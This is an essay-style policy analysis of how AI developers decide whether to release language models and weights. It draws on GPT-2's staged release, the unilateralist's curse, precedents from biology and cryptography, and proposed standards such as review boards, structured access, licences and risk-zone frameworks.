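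Withholding the model also made it harder to study. Shevlane found that OpenAI put limiting the model's spread ahead of giving researchers access, although many researchers believed they could have helped to assess the risks. Its four partnerships were a small substitute for wider access. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argued that secrecy was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

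The hardest objection to answer was that the delay hindered defenders more than attackers. Howard estimated that anyone could retrain GPT-2 in a month on ten rented servers for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with mistakes. A government planning to interfere in an election could easily afford this, but a small organisation trying to defend against it might not. He expected the delay to give people at least a couple of months to prepare. The Brown students reported a similar cost, and their replication took six months to appear. Howard never decided whether OpenAI should publish, because publishing would bring misuse sooner but withholding the model would leave people with fewer defences.

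According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to replicate but might set a precedent. OpenAI had hoped for roughly such a precedent. It had said from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2, but that it wanted fewer people to do so at first and wanted to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

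### When does publishing help defenders?

OpenAI and its critics both borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from the practice of telling a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that secrecy doesn't stop determined attackers and that defenders need to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether lessons from software security carry over to AI.

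A publication helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have obtained the same knowledge anyway. It therefore makes the most difference to those who can apply the research but could not have done it themselves. Publishing a model's weights helps attackers who can't afford to train one, while publishing code helps those who couldn't write it. A wealthy state may need neither, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by how much it helps the most capable attacker.

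They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because any laboratory could say that. They recommend asking which policy the whole field should follow.

For defenders, it matters whether they already have the knowledge, how many people will work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how easily that defence can spread. The table applies these questions to a software flaw and to a model like GPT-2.

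| | A flaw in software | A model that writes convincing text |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Some states would, but people with less money or skill might not |
| Do defenders need the publication? | Yes, the software's maker must know of the flaw to fix it | Large platforms may not, since they employ their own AI researchers |
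| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Only a partial one, because detectors make mistakes and attackers adapt |
| How does the defence spread? | Often by automatic update | Platforms can install detectors, but readers have to change their habits |

The analogy is weakest on the last two points, because AI that imitates people exploits social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to pose as a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it widely could mean monitoring ordinary calls and wrongly flagging some. Attackers can also use a public detector to filter their own output. GROVER's makers found that the fake articles that got past their detector were harder to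 catch afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many new examples.

Physical locks are a closer comparison. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They offer a way to reason about misuse without measuring it, and they leave out the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh the harm. Their conclusion also depends on the kind of misuse, because the comparison with software flaws fits much better when a model's main danger is that it finds such flaws, as with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

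### Success or needless precaution?

When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It would also have seen none if the model was harmless, if the model was dangerous but OpenAI had held it back for long enough, or if misuse had gone unnoticed.

The lack of visible harm by November was only weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, as an example with hypothetical numbers shows. Suppose someone thought in February that GPT-2 was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A harmless model would cause no visible harm by November, but suppose a dangerous one also had an 80% chance of causing none, because OpenAI was withholding it and much misuse is hidden. Seeing no harm should then raise the person's confidence that GPT-2 was harmless from 50% to only 56%.

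The period after November is more informative, because by then anyone could download the full model. The Decoder wrote in 2026 that the feared harms never materialised. The preparations can hardly explain much of this, since OpenAI itself considered its best detector too inaccurate to work alone. More likely, GPT-2 was not good enough to cause those harms. Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting consistently convincing messages out of it was still difficult without a lot of human supervision. The precaution therefore looks unnecessary in hindsight, but OpenAI couldn't have known this in February, and finding out required only a short delay.

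Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI, later drew a similar lesson. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing the decision to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By then, training a GPT-2-class model cost about $20, or 2,500 times less than the Brown students' estimate.

The episode is better evidence about whether developers can delay a release than about whether delay prevents harm. OpenAI kept to its schedule for nine months, and no equivalent model was public for six of them. But nothing OpenAI learned in that time led it to stop a release. In August it said that misuse or a partner's findings could change its plans, but it did not say how much misuse would be enough. OpenAI was also not selling GPT-2, so it lost no customers by waiting. It did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3, which it sold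 through an API.

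## Why not let each developer decide alone?

OpenAI, Connor Leahy and two students at Brown University each decided alone whether to publish a model built like GPT-2. Once the students put theirs online in August 2019, anyone could download such a model, however careful OpenAI and Leahy had been.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the general problem the "unilateralist's curse". If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, whoever is most optimistic about it decides for all of them. This can happen even when nobody is greedy or reckless, because well-meaning people can disagree about whether the action would do good.

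### One mistake is enough

Suppose five developers have equivalent models, and publishing the weights of any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With n developers who each err with probability p, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a majority of the five had to agree first, a harmful release would take at least three mistakes, and its chance would fall to 0.9%.

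Too much caution can cause the opposite problem. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless model dangerous, a rule that all five must agree would block 41% of harmless releases. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

| Rule for five developers | Chance that a harmful model gets out | Chance that a harmless model stays blocked |
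|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Unanimity makes sense only if releasing a harmful model is far worse than blocking a harmless one. If harmful and harmless models are equally common, unanimity beats majority voting when releasing a harmful model is more than about 47 times as bad. That could be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it is very unlikely to be true of one that writes slightly better spam.

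The 10% is only an example, and the real figure depends on how obvious the harm is. In Bostrom and colleagues' mathematical model, each developer's estimate of a release's value is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), a single developer has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit, and the chance that at least one of five does so is 58%. If the harm is three times as large, that second chance falls to 0.7%. The curse therefore mostly affects language models whose dangers are hard to see.

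These figures also assume that developers make their mistakes independently. But they run many of the same tests, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Suppose that half the time all five rely on one shared judgement, which is wrong 10% of the time, and otherwise judge separately. The chance of a harmful release then falls from 41% to about 25% if each decides alone, but rises from 0.9% to about 5% under majority voting. If they always shared one judgement, both figures would be 10% and voting would make no difference. Voting also can't correct the bias that developers share because they all earn money from releasing models.

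A vote among developers also leaves out people who could have built such a model but thought it too dangerous to try. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and ask whether someone who intends to ignore an unfavourable result should get a vote, but they don't settle either issue.

A developer can partly correct for the curse without a vote. Its decision to release matters only if everyone else has held back, so it should ask what it would believe if it knew it was the most optimistic of the group. In one worked example, a developer with one equally placed rival should release only if it estimates the benefit at more than about half a typical error. With three such rivals, the threshold rises to a whole typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse mainly affects those who ignore their own fallibility, and that people wrongly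 see it as a flaw in all collective action. But a company that held itself to this stricter threshold would lose sales. It would also need to know how many rivals have similar models, which those rivals may keep secret.

History gives some reason to doubt that conformity is good policy. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much recognised progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they needed more unilateral action. Both explanations are plausible but hard to test. Ellsberg's case is a poor guide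 to releasing models, though, because he exposed what his colleagues wanted to hide, and a norm for releasing weights need not cover whistleblowers.

### Rediscovering the same harms

Liang and colleagues share the worry about a single reckless release, but they also give a more practical reason for cooperation. Developers that work separately each use their own resources, and expose the public to harm, to discover the same problems. If five developers each find 60% of the serious faults in a type of model, and their searches are independent, together they find about 99%. Some duplication is still useful, since a second team can confirm what the first one found.

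Liang and colleagues' point is a good reason for developers to share findings, but a weaker reason for them to make release decisions together. Two companies could exchange every test result and still release their models on different terms. Sharing findings also puts them at less of a competitive disadvantage than sharing methods, because a rival can learn little about how to build a model from a list of its failures. The list might embarrass the company that publishes it, which is one reason to have a norm that applies to everyone.

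### Who has the right to decide?

Even a developer that always judged correctly would have to explain why it should be the one to decide. Its decisions affect people who had no say in them, including those who lose money to machine-written fraud and those who go without a useful model because a company withheld it. Liang and colleagues use "democratising" AI to mean collective decision-making through fair procedures, though they note that the term often means giving everyone access. They say the main question is "how the community should decide".

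This argument doesn't depend on developers making mistakes, so it holds even when their judgements are identical or only one company has a given model. Its weakness is that it gives no reason to think AI researchers have the authority that developers lack. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three people able to take an action favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. Liang and colleagues want members from universities, industry and civil society on their proposed review board, but the board couldn't stop a release. The developer would make the final decision and could reject the board's advice if it did so openly.

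### The case against shared norms

Companies that already lead the field would probably have the most influence over any norm, because they have the most relevant knowledge and the most staff to send to meetings. They would prefer norms that protect their position. For example, a norm against publishing weights would protect a company that sells access to its own model from its cheapest competitors. Expensive safety checks would also burden smaller developers more. If every release needed $5 million of outside testing, that would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model, but 50% to the cost of IBM's $10 million Granite model. An exemption for weaker models would help, but somebody would have to decide which models qualify and update the criteria as models improved.

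Liang and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that a board dominated by developers would not gain public trust, "and rightfully so", but that one without any developers might achieve little and lose touch with reality. It is also fair to compare a flawed norm with having none, which leaves leading companies to decide on their own and outsiders without an agreed standard for judging them.

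Secrecy does harm even when everyone agrees to it. It kept most researchers from studying GPT-2, and a general norm of withholding would protect every developer from unwelcome findings about bias or security. The benefits of openness are also hard to predict. A committee can easily imagine a fraudster using a model, but not a discovery nobody has made yet, so even fair members may lean towards withholding.

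A deeper objection is that developers may have no shared values to write down. In the unilateralist's curse, people disagree because some misjudge a single true value, so a majority is more likely to be right than the most optimistic member. But in 2022 EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience favoured broad openness while Google published only papers on its largest models, and they may not have been disagreeing about facts. Someone who thinks that spreading power widely justifies some extra fraud hasn't made a factual error. When the disagreement is about values, a vote only lets the larger group impose its priorities. The staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* made a similar value judgment in 1979 when they published the workings of the hydrogen bomb. They accepted that this might help other countries build one, but thought public scrutiny of nuclear policy mattered more.

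Liang and colleagues don't expect consensus. They hope norms will develop from decisions about a particular researcher, model and purpose, since people who disagree about openness in general may still agree about a specific case. This approach seems realistic for research access, where a bad decision affects one project, but it is less reassuring for publishing weights, because publication can't be undone.

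### What researchers said in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked AI researchers about publication norms in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. Fifty-nine percent agreed that institutions should review research for possible harm before publishing it, including 20% who agreed strongly. Researchers who knew more about AI safety were more likely to agree.

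Researchers also distinguished between the parts of a project, with 84% saying that a high-level description of the methods must always be shared but only 22% saying this of the trained model. They thought people should generally be encouraged, but not required, to share code, training data and models. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly, so there was some common ground in 2019, though it did not include a duty to publish weights.

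The survey question described a norm of serious discussion within each institution. Every developer could follow that norm and still decide alone, so the 59% does not show support for a common authority. The low response rate and the date also matter, since the survey came before ChatGPT and most of the commercial pressure that developers now face. One conference, NeurIPS, soon went a little further than discussion. In 2020 it required authors to describe their work's impact on society and rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

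Zhang and colleagues also compared the researchers' trust in institutions with the American public's, and found differences that complicate the case for a single legitimate authority. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers gave the United Nations 1.74 and the public gave it 1.06. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. Researchers trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations most.

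### Biologists' pauses

The best-known example of scientists agreeing to hold back comes from biology. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. They paused until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to regulate it in 1976. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau describes this as the moment biologists lost their freedom from government control.

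The pause was meant to last a few months, until a meeting. Most of the people who agreed to it were doing the experiments themselves, and many depended on NIH money, so the later rules could be enforced. There was also hardly any biotechnology industry to lose sales. Language model developers today have customers, investors and rivals who may not stop.

In the early 2000s, some people thought two studies could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. A harder test came in 2011 and 2012, with papers by two teams that had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised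 versions, and by June both journals had published the research.

The attempt to withhold details came too late, because the experiments were finished and other scientists already knew of the results. There was also no working system for sharing the withheld details only with people who needed them, such as health officials watching for dangerous strains. Flu researchers did better at pausing the work. They announced a 60-day halt in January 2012 and extended it to about a year. This suggests that language model developers should agree on how to handle a dangerous ability before anyone has trained a model that has it.

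### Reporting software flaws

Computer security has a much longer-lasting norm called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw gives the program's maker a fixed time to repair it, often 90 days, before publishing. OpenAI borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from this practice. The maker gets time to protect its customers, and the finder gets credit and sometimes a reward. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix it.

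The norm works even when people disagree about the value of openness, because both sides gain from following it. It fits the release of a model less well, because there is often nothing like a patch. AI also strains the norm even for software flaws, because it finds them much faster. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks of starting. Somebody still has to check and repair each one before its deadline.

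### Cryptography in the 1970s

Cryptographers have argued about publication for half a century, mostly with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the ideas behind modern cryptography. They had used no secret material, but the NSA regarded their technique as classified (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

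Efforts to restrict cryptography research began with threats. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned a professional society that presenting cryptography papers at a conference could break arms-export law. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the NSA was behind the letter. Officials also ordered a Wisconsin professor, George Davida, to keep an invention secret or risk a fine and two years in prison. They gave no reason or end date. The conference went ahead, and the government withdrew the order after protests. Inman also wanted a law to restrict cryptography research, but it had no chance in Congress. By then it was too late to keep the subject secret. When three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered copies of their report on a new encryption system, they received 7,000 requests.

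A voluntary arrangement did better. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how a group of academics and the NSA's lawyer designed it. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would explain any objections as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or comply. The NSA raised concerns about two of about 46 papers and settled both cases amicably with the authors.

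The system suited a small field. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the work well enough to judge it. But the agency feared that one "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and this fear grew as companies moved into the field. The arrangement lasted about ten years and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Research on language models already involves many more people and far more money than cryptography research did then.

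Davida cast the group's only vote against the plan. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge of direct use, and he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory. It never did, but there was good reason to be wary of the NSA as a reviewer. In the 1970s the agency had pressed IBM to shorten the keys in a national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which left an attacker 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 bits would have. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Review by an agency with its own interests is safer when authors can refuse its requests, as they could here.

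Neither side later thought it had judged especially well. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that strong encryption had spread more slowly than he feared, and that he would now ask how soon researchers could protect companies' information. Hellman thought he had been right about the need for encryption but regretted how he decided to fight for it. He said he had stopped asking what was right and had thought about his own impact. His regret is a reason to seek outside judgement even when the person deciding alone turns out to be correct.

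### The dispute of 2026

AI reopened the argument in July 2026, when Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Anthropic published the finding along with a lesser result on the widely used cipher AES. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that no system in use was at risk. There was therefore little reason to delay publication. HAWK's designers withdrew it from a US standards competition the next day. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better. The world was already replacing its encryption with "post-quantum" methods, designed to resist future quantum computers, and attacks at this stage would show which ones to trust.

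Publication also lets other people check the work. Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could run the attack on HAWK to see whether it succeeded, but that subtler results, such as the one on AES, often need human experts to check them, even when a computer has verified the proof.

In November Anthropic tried a more cautious procedure for findings about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It sent drafts to the US government and to outside cryptographers. More than 20 cryptographers set up a review group and concluded that the main attack fell far short of breaking the standards. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, the same day the group released its statement. By then, rumours had spread that AI had broken the internet's encryption. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are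 Put to the Test*, notes the irony that people took the creation of a group meant to give calm advice as a sign of disaster. Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes a critic who blamed the panic on weeks of needless secrecy about a harmless result.

The critic had a point about the lattice papers, but only expert review could have shown that they were harmless. The procedure gave defenders an independent opinion, and the secrecy ended within weeks. The reviewers also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them, which would save others from repeating the work.

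A second set of findings is still secret. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government about them and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they named no algorithm and will not publish their methods. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* described the NSA as asking them to confine the work to small teams in close contact with the agency. Both companies appear to be continuing the research.

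*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but not slower research. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer whose company sells encryption products, argues that decades of open scrutiny made cryptography strong, and that discoveries won't stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Her distinction is also useful for language models, because a developer can study a dangerous ability without telling everyone how to reproduce it.

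Secrecy does less harm here than it did in the bird-flu case, because defenders can act without the details. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, so everyone else can move to those without knowing what is wrong with the old methods. But outsiders have to take the urgency on trust, and the official statements are hard to reconcile. On 2 December the NSA wrote of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that such knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to move their own systems to the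 new standards by mid-2027.

This arrangement may hold for a while because few organisations know the secret. But Anthropic and OpenAI expect that others could make similar discoveries, and a developer that does so next year will not have agreed to anything.

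## What shared release standards have been proposed?

With a written standard, new developers would at least know what other developers expect of them. Researchers, companies and non-profit groups have proposed several such standards since 2021. Some cover who should review a release, and others cover which tests should come before it or what users must agree to. Almost all leave the final decision to the developer.

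### The foundation models review board

In May 2022 Liang and colleagues proposed a foundation models review board, which would follow a five-step process to help developers give outside researchers access to their models.

1. A developer publishes a call for proposals, listing the models it is offering and the research questions it considers most important.
2. A researcher sends in a proposal of two or three pages. It explains the purpose of the work, the access and computing power needed, the harm the work could do and how the researcher would limit that harm.
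3. The board's chairs assign at least three reviewers, including the developer. They judge the proposal's scientific merit, its importance and its ethics statement. They can also question the researcher and negotiate over the type of access.
4. The chairs summarise the reviews and recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal.
5. The developer makes the final decision and, if it approves, provides the access. If it departs from the board's recommendation, the wider community can see that it did.

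Suppose a company sells access to a model through an API and lists privacy among the topics in its call for research proposals. A researcher has found that a small open model sometimes repeats real telephone numbers from its training data. She wants to know whether the company's much larger model does this more often, and which of its weights store the numbers, so she asks for a copy of the weights. In her ethics statement, she acknowledges that the tests will turn up real people's numbers and promises to publish only totals and delete the rest.

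The researcher's reviewers are an engineer from the company, a privacy lawyer and a computer scientist from another university. The engineer objects that a copy of the weights could leak. The lawyer asks whether the API would be enough, and she answers that it shows only the model's text, while she needs to examine the model's internals. They agree that she will work on the weights on the company's own computers, and the chairs recommend approval. The company can still refuse, perhaps because it fears lawsuits from the people whose numbers turn up, but then everyone learns that it rejected a proposal the board supported.

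The board's influence would come from this publicity and from the discussion, which Liang and colleagues expected to change some developers' minds. They left open whether the board should publish proposals, reviews and reviewers' names, but favoured openness unless there was a strong reason for confidentiality. Without knowing the reasons for a recommendation, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer was right to reject it.

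Liang and colleagues left the norms to develop from the board's decisions on individual requests, as common law develops from court cases. But the board would hear a case only after a developer had issued a call. A company could therefore avoid explaining a refusal by never issuing a call, whereas a defendant usually can't keep a dispute out of court by ignoring it.

The board would also have had no say over commercial products or trials with users, so it would not have reviewed the launch of ChatGPT six months later. Liang and colleagues included no step for a developer that wants to publish weights to everyone, since each case concerns a particular researcher's request. Both kinds of release affect far more people than research access does.

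Nobody appears to have set up the review board, probably in part because developers would have had to volunteer for a process that could embarrass them just as their models were becoming very valuable. The Stanford centre behind the proposal later appointed an advisory board for its Foundation Model Transparency Index, but Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says that board advises the team that produces the index.

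### Structured access

A developer can control access without a board by letting people use a model but not giving them a copy. Liang and colleagues call this "structured access", a term they took from Toby Shevlane, who also wrote the Oxford thesis on GPT-2.

The simplest form of limited access is an API that returns text, but a developer can reveal more without handing over the weights. In a 2021 commentary for Stanford CRFM, Sastry suggested giving people different levels of access depending on how much they are trusted. Most users would see only the model's answers, while approved auditors could inspect its weights. Researchers could also send the developer an analysis to run and get back the results, as some do with health records. Sastry warned that showing outsiders more of a model's workings may make the model easier to steal, which could defeat the aim of limiting misuse.

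Thinking Machines, an American AI company, now lets customers fine-tune models through a service called Tinker while keeping the weights itself. Customers supply their own data and training procedure, and the company watches for misuse and can cut off their access. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, concedes that this kind of fine-tuning allows worse misuse than an ordinary API does, but less serious misuse than open weights do.

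*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes letting credentialed researchers download some powerful models. Its examples of credentialed access include the UK Biobank, which shares health data only with approved scientists who meet its security standards. Allowing downloads gives up the main advantage of structured access, because a developer can't revoke access to a model once someone has the file. The paper also suggests sandboxes, where researchers work with a model without direct access to its weights. The LLaMA leak is a good reason to prefer sandboxes.

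Structured access lets a developer control how its model is used but doesn't determine what rules the developer should apply, so two companies with identical access systems could admit entirely different people.

### Guidance from the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, universities and civil society groups, has written guidance for research and products. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should report what their work adds, why they did it, how much computing power it took and what harm it might lead to. They should also make it normal to discuss such harm. Laboratory heads should review possible harm earlier in a project and commend researchers who identify it. Conferences and journals should consider harm in ordinary peer review and set up a separate process for judging papers by their risk.

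An early review could prevent a repeat of the bird-flu dispute, in which scientists had finished the experiments before anyone asked whether to publish the results. Conferences can also enforce standards by rejecting papers. But a company can put a paper or a model on its own website, and Partnership on AI acknowledged that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review. It left advisory bodies and a ranking of research by risk for later work, and warned that its recommendations could create a false sense of security.

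In 2023 Partnership on AI turned to the release of finished models with its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A developer chooses one of three types of model and one of four types of release, and receives a list of suggested practices. Under the guidance, someone publishing the weights of a music generator should test it for bias and harmful output and disclose its "key ingredients", such as its architecture and the computing power used. A developer offering a frontier model through an API should also give outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time before launch. The guidance advises developers who want to publish a frontier model's weights to begin with restricted access and a staged rollout. Open release might become viable later if they can demonstrate adequate safeguards.

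The developer classifies its own model, and the categories have become outdated. A model counts as frontier if it is significantly more capable than the current state of the art, so a company that only matched the leader could argue for a less demanding category. A model also counts as frontier if its developer lets it act in the real world, which would now cover many ordinary assistants. A list of specific dangerous abilities would probably stay useful longer than a comparison with other available models.

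### The joint practices of 2022

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) sets out the joint recommendations of Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, three companies that sold access to language models. They said providers should forbid uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce the rules by filtering content, limiting the rate of requests and approving customers' applications before launch. They also said providers should test their models, document known weaknesses and publish what they learn about misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent supportive statements.

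The three companies based these practices on their own experience with APIs, so they probably had to change little to follow them. They didn't name any ability that would make a model too dangerous to release. They hoped the practices would also help developers who publish weights, but a developer can't limit requests to a model running on someone else's computer. Percy Liang, the lead author of the review board proposal, welcomed the statement as a first step and wanted academics and civil society to help develop the next one. He said the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

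### Licences and transparency reports

Developers who publish weights can attach legal conditions. A responsible-use licence lists forbidden uses and typically requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, to impose the same restrictions. Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Hugging Face used such licences. Partnership on AI recommends them for some open releases.

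A licence may restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation to lose, but it does little to stop a criminal. To enforce it, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and persuade a court that the licence binds them, which is uncertain because copyright may not cover weights. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it.

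Tse and colleagues note that modified versions of a model uploaded to hosting platforms don't reliably keep the original restrictions, so someone may download one without seeing those terms. Some developers don't impose any restrictions on use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI published GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which forbids no particular use.

A standard transparency report is meant only to make developers disclose the same information in the same form. The Transparency Index and Partnership on AI's list of key ingredients are both steps towards this. For models that reason at length before answering, Tse and colleagues would also have developers report whether their safety monitoring checks all of the reasoning or only the final answer. Such reports make models easier to compare, but they don't stop a developer from disclosing an alarming test result and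 releasing the model anyway.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, argued that norms would have to become part of funding, conference submissions and the running of model repositories. If a developer had not documented a model, a funder could then refuse a grant, or a repository could refuse to host the model. The developer could still share the weights by torrent, but less conveniently.

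### When may a developer publish weights?

More recent proposals deal directly with publishing weights, which the review board did not cover. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in July 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published an update of its R1 model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure whether a model helps people make such weapons, so the updated R1 may have been safer than Opus 4, but DeepSeek did not have to show that it was.

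Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, for which government AI safety institutes would develop risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer could justify a release with a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model meets the standard.

Tse and colleagues set out more detailed criteria in their November 2026 framework, which sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by offering an API or giving access only to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

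To place a model in a zone, a developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what they could make it do and how well society could withstand the harm. An unchanged model could therefore move from yellow to green if society's defences improved. The tests have to cover the worst case, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, and compare the result with what people can already get. The skill needed to remove safeguards offers little protection, because one professional team can remove them and publish the altered model for everyone else.

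The framework takes its red lines from a companion document, but the final choice of zone depends on overall judgement, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of consistent criteria for acceptable risk as an unsolved problem.

Z.AI, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, had already tried something like the yellow zone. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI also published a record of 2,436 flaws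 in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons.

Two weeks was a short delay compared with the 90 days that people who find software flaws often allow for repairs. Z.AI also announced the length in advance, which fits badly with the principle that evidence should decide when a stage ends, though a fixed date tells defenders how long they have.

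*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) focuses on the timing of a release. It models release as a game in which the developer first commits to a window, and attackers and defenders then respond. Both sides get their new abilities from the same model, so the defenders' head start depends on the developer. If defenders with early access can repair half of the remaining flaws every four weeks, they will have repaired 29% after two weeks and 88% after twelve.

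Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in more stages. A developer would begin with a monitored API for a few users, give vetted defenders and safety researchers deeper access, then open access to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. For its own Inkling models, the company ran internal tests, brought in four outside organisations and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines admits that its staged proposal is not a complete standard, because it has not settled what evidence should justify each step or what should stop a release from going further.

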